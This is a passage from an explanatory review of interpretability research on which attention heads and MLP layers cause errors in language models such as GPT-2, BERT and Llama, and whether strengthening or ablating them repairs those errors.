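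Anyone applying this repair would also need to know which questions have a false premise and which words are false. Yuan and colleagues tried to detect the errors from the model's uncertainty, but two standard measures did little better than chance. A third did much better, but it groups the model's answers by whether they are correct, which a user wouldn't know.

### Counting closing parentheses

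A line of code needs as many closing parentheses as opening ones. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), Rai, Moran and colleagues tested whether seven decoder models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, could supply the closing ones. Each prompt was a comment about printing a number, followed by an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(523`. The correct continuation here is `)))`, which the models treat as a single token. All seven models were always right when the line needed one or two closing parentheses. Most did badly when it needed three or four, and the four GPT-2 models were always wrong when it needed four.

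Rai and colleagues multiplied each head's output at the last token by the model's output matrix to see which of the four closing tokens the head favoured. Of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, 38 favoured the right token at least 70% of the time for one number of parentheses, three did so for two numbers, and one did so for three. One head in CodeLlama was right almost every time for all four numbers, while the complete model averaged 96%. Most heads raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together, so the answer depended on the sum of their contributions. The researchers concluded that the models make errors because unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones.

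They tested this by strengthening the reliable heads. They ranked the heads on training examples and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%, and ten heads were enough to bring four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening 60 heads brought every model to about 100%, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. (GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so 60 of them is hardly a few.)

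The researchers strengthened the same heads regardless of the number of parentheses, and the models stayed almost perfect on one and two parentheses. So the repair did more than push the models towards longer tokens. Unlike the repair for colours, it can also be applied to a new question without knowing the right answer.

But the test examples differ very little. For a given number of parentheses, only the three-digit number changes between prompts. If the model ignores that number, as it should, all 150 test examples are nearly the same question, and an increase from 0% to 100% means the repair worked on one prompt, not on 150 independent problems. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the method's effectiveness.

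The researchers also checked whether strengthening 20 heads harmed the models' general coding ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama solved one fewer, Pythia-6.9B solved one more and Llama 2 7B solved nine more. When they used the method on arithmetic, with heads selected for that task, the gains were smaller and uneven. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL still got no additions right.

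Two further experiments show how hard it is to infer a cause from a successful repair. In Pythia, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and strengthening either set gave about 100% accuracy, so neither can be the only source of the right answer. In GPT-2 Medium, they strengthened ten reliable heads and then added five heads that activation patching had identified as important for the task. Accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%, which shows that strengthening heads a task needs can make performance worse. These five heads act at earlier tokens and prepare information for other heads, so their stronger output may have disrupted later processing.

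The intervention also leaves the unreliable components in place. It shows that a few heads can outweigh them, not that a few heads caused the errors. Rai and colleagues attribute the errors to a large number of components.

### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) makes the most precise claim of the four. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly chose 9.8 when the prompt was the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" followed by "Answer:". It chose 9.11 when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it.

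Sandoval copied internal values from the first format into the second. Copying the output of a whole layer produced gibberish, but copying only the attention output of layer 10 corrected the answer. Copying in the opposite direction made the model answer wrongly in the format that had worked. Sandoval then tried subsets of the 32 heads in layer 10. Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, seven were never enough, and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Sandoval concluded that even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers.

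The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But the model always chose its most probable next token, with a fixed random seed. Repeating a question under those settings should give the same answer, so the 1,000 successes count as only one, and the interval doesn't estimate the success rate on other questions.

When Sandoval tried other pairs of numbers, the result was much weaker:

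| Pair | With "Q:" and "A:" | After copying attention |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Still wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not needed |

Sandoval describes this as success on four of five pairs, but the model made an error on only two of them, and the intervention corrected one. All the evidence about the eight heads therefore comes from a single pair of numbers.

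Several details also conflict. In one figure, each even-numbered head succeeds by itself, but in a table, no single head does. An appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" format as the one that gives the right answer. Sandoval reports a 95% error rate for a third format, the model's chat format, although a model that always chooses its most probable token should be wrong either every time or never. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times would take about 6.6 million runs, which is more than 360 a second over the four to five hours of computing that Sandoval reports.

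The division into even and odd heads is also implausible. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so their numbering is largely arbitrary. Swapping an even-numbered head with its odd-numbered neighbour, along with their parameters, would not change the model's answers. There is no obvious reason why training would put one function in the even positions. A pattern this perfect could come from the code that selects the heads, and an independent replication would need to rule that out.

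Another problem is that the two formats have different lengths. Sandoval copied values position by position, so a value computed for one word could end up at another. The results probably still show that attention in layer 10 affects the answer to this question. The format's tokens accounted for 75.6% of the layer's attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one. Changing that share had no effect on the error, so this is another case where a difference in attention accompanied an error without causing it.

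### Why these tasks are easier than reading comprehension

The repairs worked on tasks where very little changes from one question to the next, and most of them used information that nobody would have about a new question:

| Task | What changed between questions | What the researchers needed for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | The objects and colours | Which two colours were wrong |
| False facts | The film or prize, the false fact and the template | Which words were false |
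| Parentheses | The number to print and how many parentheses to close | Training examples with known answers |
| Decimals | The pair of numbers | The same question in a format that worked |

A fixed template always puts the important words in about the same place, which makes a head easier to find but harder to interpret. For example, a head that attends to whatever comes just before the question mark may look like one that finds the false date.

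The tasks also have few possible answers, three for colours and four for parentheses, so the researchers can check which answer each head favours. A 150-token SQuAD passage has 11,325 possible answer spans. Most are never serious candidates, but the plausible wrong answers differ from passage to passage.

The errors in these studies are also unusually regular. A model that fails every time on one template probably does so for the same reason, so one repair can fix all the errors. BERT's errors on SQuAD don't share a pattern like this. Researchers tend to choose regular errors because they are easier to study, which makes success more likely. Even then, success isn't guaranteed. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports that the best single head had less than 7% of the effect of the MLP layers and corrected no answers.

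*When Context Changes* (2026) comes somewhat closer to reading comprehension. It covers cases where a text replaces an old value with a new one but the model answers with the old one. Both candidates are in the text, like Anna and Peter. In Pythia-160M, which has 144 heads like BERT-base, removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of errors on separate examples, compared with 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. In two of the heads, the error came from where they attended, while the information they passed on still favoured the new value. This is very close to what the hypothesis describes as a wrong dependency. However, more than 60% of the errors remained, on a task much simpler than SQuAD.

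### What would carry over to BERT

Researchers can patch or scale heads in BERT as they do in GPT-2, but the particular heads found in GPT-2 don't have exact counterparts in BERT. A mover head in GPT-2 copies a word to the last token, whereas BERT scores "Anna" at the word's position in the passage. The closest equivalent to an inhibition head would be one that lowers the start score at "Peter".

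Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's colour errors come from a signal that arrives late. This also seems less likely to be the main problem in BERT, because its passage tokens can attend to the question from the first layer onwards, whereas the colour words in GPT-2 come before the question and so can't attend to it.

Questions in extractive question answering can also have false premises. "When did Peter repair the clock?" has no answer in the example passage, because Anna repaired it. A version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 should decline to answer. A researcher could replace "Peter" with a placeholder, copy one head's output from that run into the original run, and measure whether the "no answer" score rises relative to the best span. As with Llama 2, the test would need to include questions with true premises, to check that the model doesn't just decline more often.

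The parentheses method may be the most promising for BERT, because it doesn't depend on knowing the answer to each new question. A researcher could measure how often each head adds more to the right name's start score than to the wrong name's, then strengthen the most reliable heads and test them on new passages. Suppose "Peter" leads by 0.3, and a reliable head contributes 0.6 to "Anna" and 0.2 to "Peter". Doubling the head's output gives "Anna" a net gain of 0.4, which corrects the answer if nothing else changes. In practice, normalisation and any later layers would also affect the result. The method also needs heads that raise the right name's score more than the wrong name's across many kinds of passage, and it isn't clear that BERT has any.

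## Why do studies disagree about which heads are responsible?

Researchers looking for harmful or reliable heads in BERT have to choose how to measure them, which fine-tuned copy of the model to use and which wrong answers to study. Different choices may well produce different lists of heads. Some of that disagreement is real, since a head that matters for one task may not matter for another, and right and wrong answers can depend on partly different heads. But much of it could arise even if the researchers were studying the same errors.

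### What an attention pattern leaves open

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single layer of attention on top. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. Replacing a trained network's attention weights with very different ones also often barely changed its predictions. If a network gives the same answer whether it attends mainly to "Anna" or mainly to "clock", it is hard to call its attention to "Anna" the reason for the answer.

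Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that someone inserts afterwards needn't resemble anything the network could have learned. In one test, they fixed the attention weights and trained a simple network that otherwise treated each word separately. It did better with the original weights than with alternatives designed to mislead, so the original weights carried information about which words matter. On some datasets, though, a network with equal weights for every word did about as well as the normal one, so the attention weights can't explain much there.

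The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Attention weights can be informative about a text even if other weights would produce the same answer. To attribute an error to a head, a researcher also needs to show that the answer would have been different if the head had attended elsewhere.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers on a task simple enough to prove results about. The model reads a string of brackets of several types, nested up to a fixed depth, and predicts which bracket can come next. After "([]", for example, the next bracket can be ")" but not "]". The obvious method is to find the last bracket that is still open, and a head using this method would attend from the last token to "(".

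A head can also identify the open bracket in other ways. A matching pair such as "[]" has no effect on what can come later, so the contributions of its two brackets only need to cancel out. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over "(", "[" and "]". The value vector of "[" has +1 in one component, that of "]" has −1 in the same component, and that of "(" has +1 in another. The square brackets then add up to zero, leaving only a third of the value of "(". The head's output therefore identifies the open bracket, although a diagram would show equal attention to all three.

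Wen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, a two-layer transformer can predict bracket sequences of any length optimally only if its attention is balanced within each matched pair of brackets. Every later closing bracket that attends to the pair must divide its attention between the two in the same ratio. Many patterns meet this condition, including attention spread evenly over all positions. Among the models they trained in the ordinary way, those with at least 97% accuracy had attention patterns visibly different from one another, and these typically didn't single out the last open bracket.

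Two researchers who train the same architecture on the same task could therefore publish quite different diagrams of its heads, both accurate. But bracket strings are much simpler than English, and training on English may favour some patterns more strongly. Wen and colleagues also limit their criticism to methods that look at one component in isolation, and say it doesn't contradict work that traces a whole circuit through a particular model.

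### Used by the model or needed for the task

When Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT, they started with those that had the lowest importance scores. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, tested whether it matters which heads go. They removed heads from BERT-base at random, then fine-tuned the rest of the model for ten epochs. These are the accuracies, averaged over three random choices of heads:

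| Heads removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 83.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 75.1% | 87.4% | 81.8% | 87.1% |

Removing a random half of the heads lowered the score by less than one point on average. Even when only about 14 heads were left, the average drop was seven points.

They also tested a translation model for which earlier research had identified the layers with the most important heads. When they removed 75% of the heads, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 28.48 if they spared the supposedly important heads and 28.35 if they removed those first. When they removed 40%, the model without the supposedly important heads scored slightly higher (29.57, compared with 29.17). In BERT, removing the top layers was not consistently better or worse than removing the bottom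 ones, but removing middle layers was worse in 14 of 16 comparisons.

This is weaker evidence against importance scores than the paper's title suggests. Budhraja and colleagues judged a head's importance by its position in the model, without calculating a score for each head. They also retrained the model after removing heads, so the remaining heads could learn whatever was missing. Their results show which heads a task needs, while ablating heads in a finished model shows which ones that model uses. The difference can be large, as it was when Cui and colleagues blocked attention within the question.

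A study that retrains BERT without a head and one that tests the finished model can therefore disagree about that head and both be right. The finished model matters more for explaining errors because it produced them. A head could cause many of those errors even if BERT would have learned the task just as well without it.

### A different seed, a different list

Two teams that fine-tune the same pre-trained BERT on the same task still get different models, because the new output parameters start from random values. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, measured how much this changes the list of important heads. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the nine tasks of GLUE, a collection that includes MNLI, MRPC and QNLI, using five random seeds for each. They gave each head a switch ξ, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and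 defined the head's importance as

I = average over inputs x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ|,

where L is the model's loss. A head scores highly if turning it down slightly would change the loss a lot, in either direction. They then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads, along with some MLPs, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

To compare the surviving heads across seeds, they used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

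κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here P is the share of heads on which two runs agree, averaged over all pairs of runs, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each run keeps half of the heads. Two unrelated runs would both keep about a quarter of the heads and both remove another quarter, so Pₑ is 0.5. A kappa of 0.2 then means that P is 0.6, so two runs agree on about 86 of the 144 heads on average, compared with 72 by chance.

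Prasanna and colleagues found kappas between 0.15 and 0.32 for heads, depending on the task. *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Rogers's article in The Gradient about the same study, gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for heads and MLPs. It adds that a few heads survived with every seed, some survived with none, and about 70% survived with some seeds but not others.

The surviving heads could differ between seeds even if BERT solved the task the same way each time, because most heads had about the same low importance score and tiny differences determined which ones survived. Random selections of heads and MLPs also mostly performed about as well as the selected ones. Such a ranking is little use for comparing the heads in the middle, but the top may be more stable. Prasanna and colleagues built much smaller models from only the heads and MLPs that had survived with all five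 seeds. For most tasks these kept between 10% and 26% of BERT's weights, yet they lost only about ten points on average.

The random seed can also affect how much accuracy falls when heads are removed. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) removed heads from BERT-base by an importance score and measured accuracy on QNLI across five seeds. With 10% of the heads removed, average accuracy was 90.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. With half removed, the average was 80.8% and the standard deviation was 3.5 points.

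Other lists are more consistent. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports the same heads for all five seeds in each of its non-random conditions, but the condition labelled "front" gave a single head and the one labelled "back" gave twelve others. In a random condition, the three listed seeds gave sets of six to eight heads. The two most similar sets shared six of the seven heads that appeared in either, and the two least similar shared five of nine.

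None of these tests used SQuAD. Until someone repeats them on SQuAD, a list of harmful heads from a single fine-tuned model may apply only to that model.

### Grammar or familiar word pairs?

A head that links "clock" to "repaired" may be following the relation between a verb and its object, or it may just link words that often occur together. On ordinary text, the two explanations predict much the same attention. In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate them in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base.

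Four methods ranked the heads by how well each head identified five relations, including subjects and objects. One method used the attention weights directly. Another hid one word of the pair and checked which other word's attention changed most. The other two were versions of these that accounted for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. All four are supposed to find the heads that encode a relation, but their rankings agreed poorly. For BERT, the rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.38.

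Ma and colleagues then added two kinds of control data on which a head that follows grammar should do badly. In one, they made sentences ungrammatical by changing a word's form, for example changing "members introduced legislation" to "members introduction legislation". In the other, they paired words at random and labelled them as related. A head that still linked the words in these examples was probably responding to familiar combinations, so they lowered its rank.

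With both controls, the correlations between methods rose by more than 0.1. The five top-ranked heads in BERT also became about nine points more accurate on pairs of words that are related but rarely occur together. With the controls, rankings from different kinds of sentence, such as short and long ones, had correlations of 0.75 to 0.96, whereas the correlation could drop to 0.22 without them.

Some of the improved agreement may be automatic, because methods that all lower the scores of the same heads will produce more similar lists. The gain on rare word pairs is harder to explain this way, and suggests that some heads appear in uncontrolled rankings because of common pairs. In a question answering error, such a head might link "Peter" to "broken" correctly in one passage because the words suit each other, then fail in the next, which would puzzle a researcher who had labelled it a grammar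 head.

### When another head takes over

Self-repair can make a method miss every head responsible for an error. Suppose the right span has a score of 3, head A gives the wrong span a score of 4, and head B adds nothing to it. If A is removed, B's contribution to the wrong span rises from 0 to 3.5, so the model still chooses the wrong span. Removing only B doesn't fix the error either, because A still gives the wrong span a score of 4.

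| Heads removed | Score of wrong span | Score of right span | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | Wrong |
| A | 3.5 | 3 | Wrong |
| B | 4 | 3 | Wrong |
| A and B | 0 | 3 | Right |

Suppose head A produces a wrong answer, and head B produces the same wrong answer only when A is removed. A researcher who removes heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters much, since neither removal corrects the answer. Attribution assigns the whole error to A, because B contributes nothing in the unchanged run. Only removing both heads shows that B can sustain the error. All three results are correct for this model, but each would lead to a different list of responsible heads.

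Testing every pair of heads would reveal B, but if attribution has already identified A, it is quicker to switch A off and test each of the other 143 heads again. Removing B then lowers the wrong span's score from 3.5 to 0, so B's effect is easy to detect.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter decoder model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport a person plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 contribute much more to the original answer. Without compensation, the answer's score should fall by at least as much as the replaced layer had directly contributed. For most prompts and layers it fell by less, and outside the late layers the size of the fall was only weakly correlated with the layer's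 direct contribution.

McGrath and colleagues switched off whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off single heads in several families of decoder models, using ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the example above, removing A gives a self-repair of −0.5 − (−4) = 3.5 for the wrong span.

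Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the other components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by assuming that a fixed share of every head's effect, say 70%, is hidden.

Rushing and Nanda also found that perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, which needs no backup head. Removing a head usually shortens a token's vector, and normalisation then scales up what is left. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If normalisation scales up the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the new score is about 14.8, so the score falls by only 0.2 instead of 0.5. The same could happen in BERT, although both studies tested only decoders.

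The measured effect of ablating a head also depends on what replaces its output. In the small decoder Pythia-160M, replacing one head's output with zeros sometimes raised the right token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token. Two researchers who ablate the same head on the same text could disagree about whether it helps or harms if one uses zeros and the other uses the head's outputs from other texts.

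### Seven heads by chance

A researcher who tests every head in BERT-base for an effect on errors runs 144 tests. At the usual 5% level, a valid test has a 5% chance of finding an effect where there is none. If no head matters, the expected number of significant results is still

144 × 0.05 = 7.2.

If no head in BERT-large affected accuracy, testing all 384 at the 5% significance level would still flag about 19 as "harmful" on average. For BERT-base, which has 144 heads, the chance of flagging at least one is over 99.9% if the tests are independent.

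False positives also make studies disagree. If two teams each flag about seven of a model's 144 heads by chance, their lists will share an average of 7.2 × 7.2 / 144, or about 0.4 heads. The teams might conclude that the harmful heads change from one dataset to another, even though the model has no harmful heads.

Studies can also disagree when some heads do matter. Suppose five heads cause errors, and two studies each have a 60% chance of detecting each one. If each study lists ten heads, an average of three will be real causes and seven will be false positives. Only about two heads will appear on both lists.

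One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035. This makes false positives rare, but it will also miss heads with real but modest effects. Testing the significant heads again on new errors is often better. Of seven false positives, only about 0.4 on average would pass a second test at the 5% level. Neither remedy helps if the tests aren't valid. SQuAD has several questions on each passage, so two errors about the same passage aren't independent, and a test that assumes they are will produce false positives more than 5% of the time.

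### Errors of more than one kind

All the comparisons so far treat "errors" as one category. That is doubtful for BERT, which can choose a span that is one word too long, pick the wrong person by relying on a shortcut, or link the question to the wrong sentence. There is no reason to expect the same heads to be responsible for all of these errors.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found evidence of a similar mixture in decoder models. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's internal vectors whether the answer the model had just given was true. Then they tested whether the probe's prediction depended on information from the question.

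One of their examples is a question about the capital of South Carolina, with the answer "Columbia". In the knockout test, they zeroed all attention from later tokens to "South Carolina" and "capital" in every layer up to the one the probe reads. If the probe's verdict changed, they called the case question-anchored. If it stayed the same, they called it answer-anchored, since the verdict evidently relied on information in the answer itself. They ran the test on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,000 test examples from each of four question sets.

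The probe's probabilities shifted substantially for question-anchored cases but hardly moved in any layer for answer-anchored ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Luo and colleagues defined the groups by whether the verdict changed. Other tests give better support. Blocking random question tokens had little effect. When they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the verdicts again shifted for question-anchored cases and stayed the same for answer-anchored ones.

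Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a case's group from the model's unaltered vectors. For three of the models, its AUC ranged from 75% to 93%. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so guessing would give 50%. Using the predicted group to adjust the answer's attention to the question helped the probe detect false answers. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's AUC on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 70.2% to 79.1%.

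The model's answers were right more often in question-anchored cases, which also tended to involve better-known people and places. A sample of wrong answers will therefore contain a higher proportion of answer-anchored cases than a sample of right ones, and that proportion will vary with how obscure the questions are. However, the knockout changes the probe's prediction about an answer the model has already written. It doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently without the question tokens, or which heads carried the information.

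Two careful studies can disagree just because their datasets contain different mixes of errors. Suppose switching off a head corrects half of the errors that depend on a link to the question and none of the others. If 80% of the errors in one dataset are of this kind, switching off the head will correct 40% of them. If only 20% are in another dataset, it will correct 10%. One team will call the head a major cause of errors and the other will hardly notice it, although the head does the same thing in both datasets.

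In BERT, a researcher could first sort the errors by blocking all attention from passage to question and checking whether "Peter" still scores higher than "Anna". If it does, the preference for "Peter" may come from something like the name's position in the passage, and it would be a mistake to look for a head that linked it to "who".

### Telling differences in method from differences in task

Studies often differ in both tasks and methods, so their published results can't show which one caused a disagreement. Hao and colleagues found that similar tasks share important heads. In The Gradient, Rogers reports that QQP shares 52 to 55 heads with MRPC, a very similar task, and just as many with MNLI, a less similar one. But Hao and colleagues scored heads by the strongest link in each example, while Prasanna and colleagues, whose results Rogers describes, removed heads until performance dropped,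 and many heads were nearly tied for removal. The conflict may be due more to these different procedures than to BERT itself.

Researchers could distinguish real differences between tasks from differences caused by the method by checking whether they appear with every sound method or on every task. One way is to fine-tune the same pre-trained BERT-base on SQuAD with five seeds and collect errors on two kinds of question, such as "who" and "when", where one wrong candidate clearly competes with the right one. The researchers would split each set of errors into random halves by passage, then use attribution, ablation and patching to rank the heads by their effect on the score gap between the two candidates. This would give 60 rankings, including many pairs that differ only in seed, question type, half or method.

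These made-up correlations illustrate what the results could look like:

| What differs between two rankings | If the methods disagree | If the question types differ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the half of the errors | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the seed | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the method | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Only the type of question | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The first row shows how closely a ranking matches the one recomputed on new errors, and the other comparisons are unlikely to show much closer agreement. If that figure is low, there are too few errors to draw conclusions about heads. With 200 errors of each type, ablating heads one at a time takes 288,000 runs, which is feasible for a model as small as BERT-base.

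Similar rankings could still share a flaw, such as missing the same backup heads, so the last step should be to turn heads off and see which errors disappear. The researcher would take the heads that rank highest for "who" errors, add any that become important once those are off, and turn off the whole group on new questions of both types. The researcher could conclude that the two types of error depend on different heads if this corrects many more "who" errors than "when" errors in all five models, does better than turning off random groups from the same layers, and makes few right answers wrong.

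## Where else can the source of an error lie, and does finding it allow a repair?

If turning off a whole group of heads corrects few errors, the cause may lie elsewhere. The MLP that follows the heads in each layer could turn correct information into a wrong answer. A head could also attend to the right word before the model has computed that word's meaning. Researchers have found evidence for both in decoder models. They have also found that knowing where an error arises is often not enough to repair it.

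### Which layers write a wrong minus sign

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the study of sign errors in mathematics, is the fullest test of both questions. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B had to find a determinant whose true value is 83. It calculated every part correctly but wrote a minus where the third term needed a plus, which turned −120 into +120 and led to an answer of 323. Because the sign could only be plus or minus, the researchers could measure the gap between the two signs' scores, as one could for "Anna" and "Peter". They called this gap the written sign's lead.

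They tested five models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on 4×4 determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus method whose formula introduces a minus sign. This gave 3,253 cases, of which 1,528 were sign errors and 1,725 were correct solutions. The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose which layers to test. Before they looked at the other 2,253, they recorded their predictions and the result that each one needed to pass. Of 29 predictions, 23 passed and five narrowly missed. This is a much better safeguard against chance findings than most studies of heads have. (The appendices disagree about which two layers the researchers had fixed in advance for Gemma-3-27B, so that model's results deserve more caution.)

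For each case, the researchers gave the model its own solution up to just before the sign and converted the vector after each layer into scores for plus and minus. They excluded cases where the written sign led by less than 2 after the final layer. In 70% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and task, the lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers. A few late MLPs contributed most of this lead, and the same MLPs contributed most of it in correct solutions.

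These MLPs didn't all behave the same way. In Qwen, the MLPs in layers 75 and 78 of 80 pushed towards minus regardless of which sign the model wrote, which the researchers call a stamp. Layer 75 added 1.74 to the lead on average when Qwen wrote a minus in a wrong solution, and took 0.72 off it when Qwen wrote a plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, the last layer's MLP supported whichever sign was already ahead, which they call an amplifier. A stamp could be the origin of an error, but an amplifier only strengthens a choice made earlier in the model, so finding one in Llama leaves the origin unknown.

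Qwen's stamp in layer 78 was present before instruction training. The researchers suggest it comes from mathematical writing, where a negative result appears as "−67" but a positive one as "67". They haven't checked this against any training text.

To test whether the late MLPs were necessary, they removed the part of the MLPs' outputs that favoured the minus sign, in up to five layers at once. This lowered the lead by 2.52 for Qwen on determinants and by 7.09 for Llama on integration by parts, far more than the same change did in random layers. But in Phi-4 it lowered the lead on determinants by only 0.19, while the same change in random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. There is therefore good causal evidence for the MLPs' role in some of the models, but none in Phi-4.

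### What the head tests rule out

Single heads had much smaller effects. In Qwen, the researchers expected one head in layer 77 to contribute most to the wrong sign. Across 147 new determinant errors, the wrong sign led the correct one by an average of 5.19. Removing the head reduced this lead by 0.17, less than 7% of the joint effect of the MLPs, and changed none of the 147 signs. Switching off all the heads in layer 77 at once also corrected no errors. In the other models where the researchers ran the single-head test, no head changed a sign.

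However, the 7% figure compares one head with several MLPs. The most influential single MLP lowered Qwen's lead by 0.46, so the head had more than a third of that effect. Gemma's heads mattered more on integration by parts, where removing all the heads that pushed towards the wrong sign lowered the lead by 0.80, compared with 0.91 for the MLPs on the same 73 errors. Each intervention changed five signs.

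The researchers also tested only five to 12 heads per model, all in late layers, and switched them off only at the token just before the sign. Earlier heads must have contributed something, because a model needs information from earlier tokens to identify the third term and write its sign correctly, and only attention can carry that information forward. If the heads carry it incorrectly or too weakly, a late MLP that favours minus may determine the sign. The tests therefore make it unlikely that one late head causes these errors, but they don't rule out attention in general as a cause.

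### The same repair in five models

The researchers then tried to repair the errors by changing a direction in the late MLPs' outputs. Let d be a vector of length 1 along which the score of minus rises and the score of plus falls. If h is the output of an MLP, the repair replaces it with

h − α(h·d)d,

where α sets the strength. Suppose h·d is 2, so the MLP favours minus. With α = 1 the new value is 0 and the MLP favours neither sign. With α = 3 it is −4, so the MLP now pushes towards plus twice as hard as it had pushed towards minus.

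These are the results on new cases with α = 3, applied to two late layers in each model:

| Model and task | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Right minus signs broken | Right plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70 of 93 (75%) | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Gemma, integration | 15 of 28 (54%) | 63 of 150 (42%) | No cases |
| Mistral-Small, determinants | 39 of 114 (34%) | 53 of 90 (59%) | 26 of 32 (81%) |
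| Mistral-Small, integration | 39 of 56 (70%) | 71 of 91 (78%) | 62 of 65 (95%) |
| Phi-4, determinants | 5 of 122 (4%) | 2 of 137 (1%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Phi-4, integration | 3 of 68 (4%) | 0 of 93 | 0 of 53 |
| Llama, determinants | 42 of 121 (35%) | 74 of 76 (97%) | 0 of 54 |
| Llama, integration | 13 of 14 (93%) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 46 |
| Qwen, determinants | 6 of 25 (24%) | 49 of 123 (40%) | 0 of 18 |
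| Qwen, integration | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 50 | No cases |

The same intervention flipped between 4% and 93% of the signs in the first column. The 93% comes from only 14 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66%. Still, the effect depends on the direction, because a random direction of the same size flipped one of 923 signs.

In Llama, the repair flipped 35% of the minus signs in wrong determinant solutions but broke 97% of the correct solutions. Nine of the 42 flips in wrong solutions also changed a correct sign to a wrong one. The direction distinguishes minus signs from plus signs but doesn't identify which signs are wrong. Llama had solved 2,306 of 2,850 determinants and made 234 sign errors, so applying the repair to every minus sign would have broken many more solutions than it fixed.

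Qwen on integration by parts is the only case where the repair corrected a large share of errors without breaking any correct answers. But Qwen never wrote a plus at these positions in that task, so the test couldn't show whether the repair leaves correct plus signs unchanged. The researchers also scored mainly the sign. With a strong intervention, the models often failed to finish with a readable answer, so it isn't clear how many corrected signs would have led to a correct result.

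Phi was the hardest model to repair, even though nearly all its errors peaked in the last quarter of the layers. On determinants, the repair lowered the wrong sign's lead by about 9 on average, but half of Phi's errors had a lead above 17.8. The researchers had predicted that Phi would be hard to repair. They conclude that knowing where a model makes a decision doesn't mean the decision can be changed there.

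That conclusion depends partly on their measure of location. The last quarter of Phi's 40 layers is still ten layers, and about 15 late MLPs together write the sign. If an error is well located only when a few layers produce it, Phi's errors are poorly located, which may be why they are hard to repair.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already questioned the connection between finding a fact inside a model and editing it. Researchers often use activation patching to find where a model holds a fact, change the model there, and take a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the location is necessary, that it is the best one to change, or that edits work better where the localization is stronger. They found that localization results did not predict where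 edits to the model's parameters would work. The colour errors in GPT-2 show how this can happen, because Merullo and colleagues corrected them by changing heads that probably hadn't caused them.

### A meaning that settles too late

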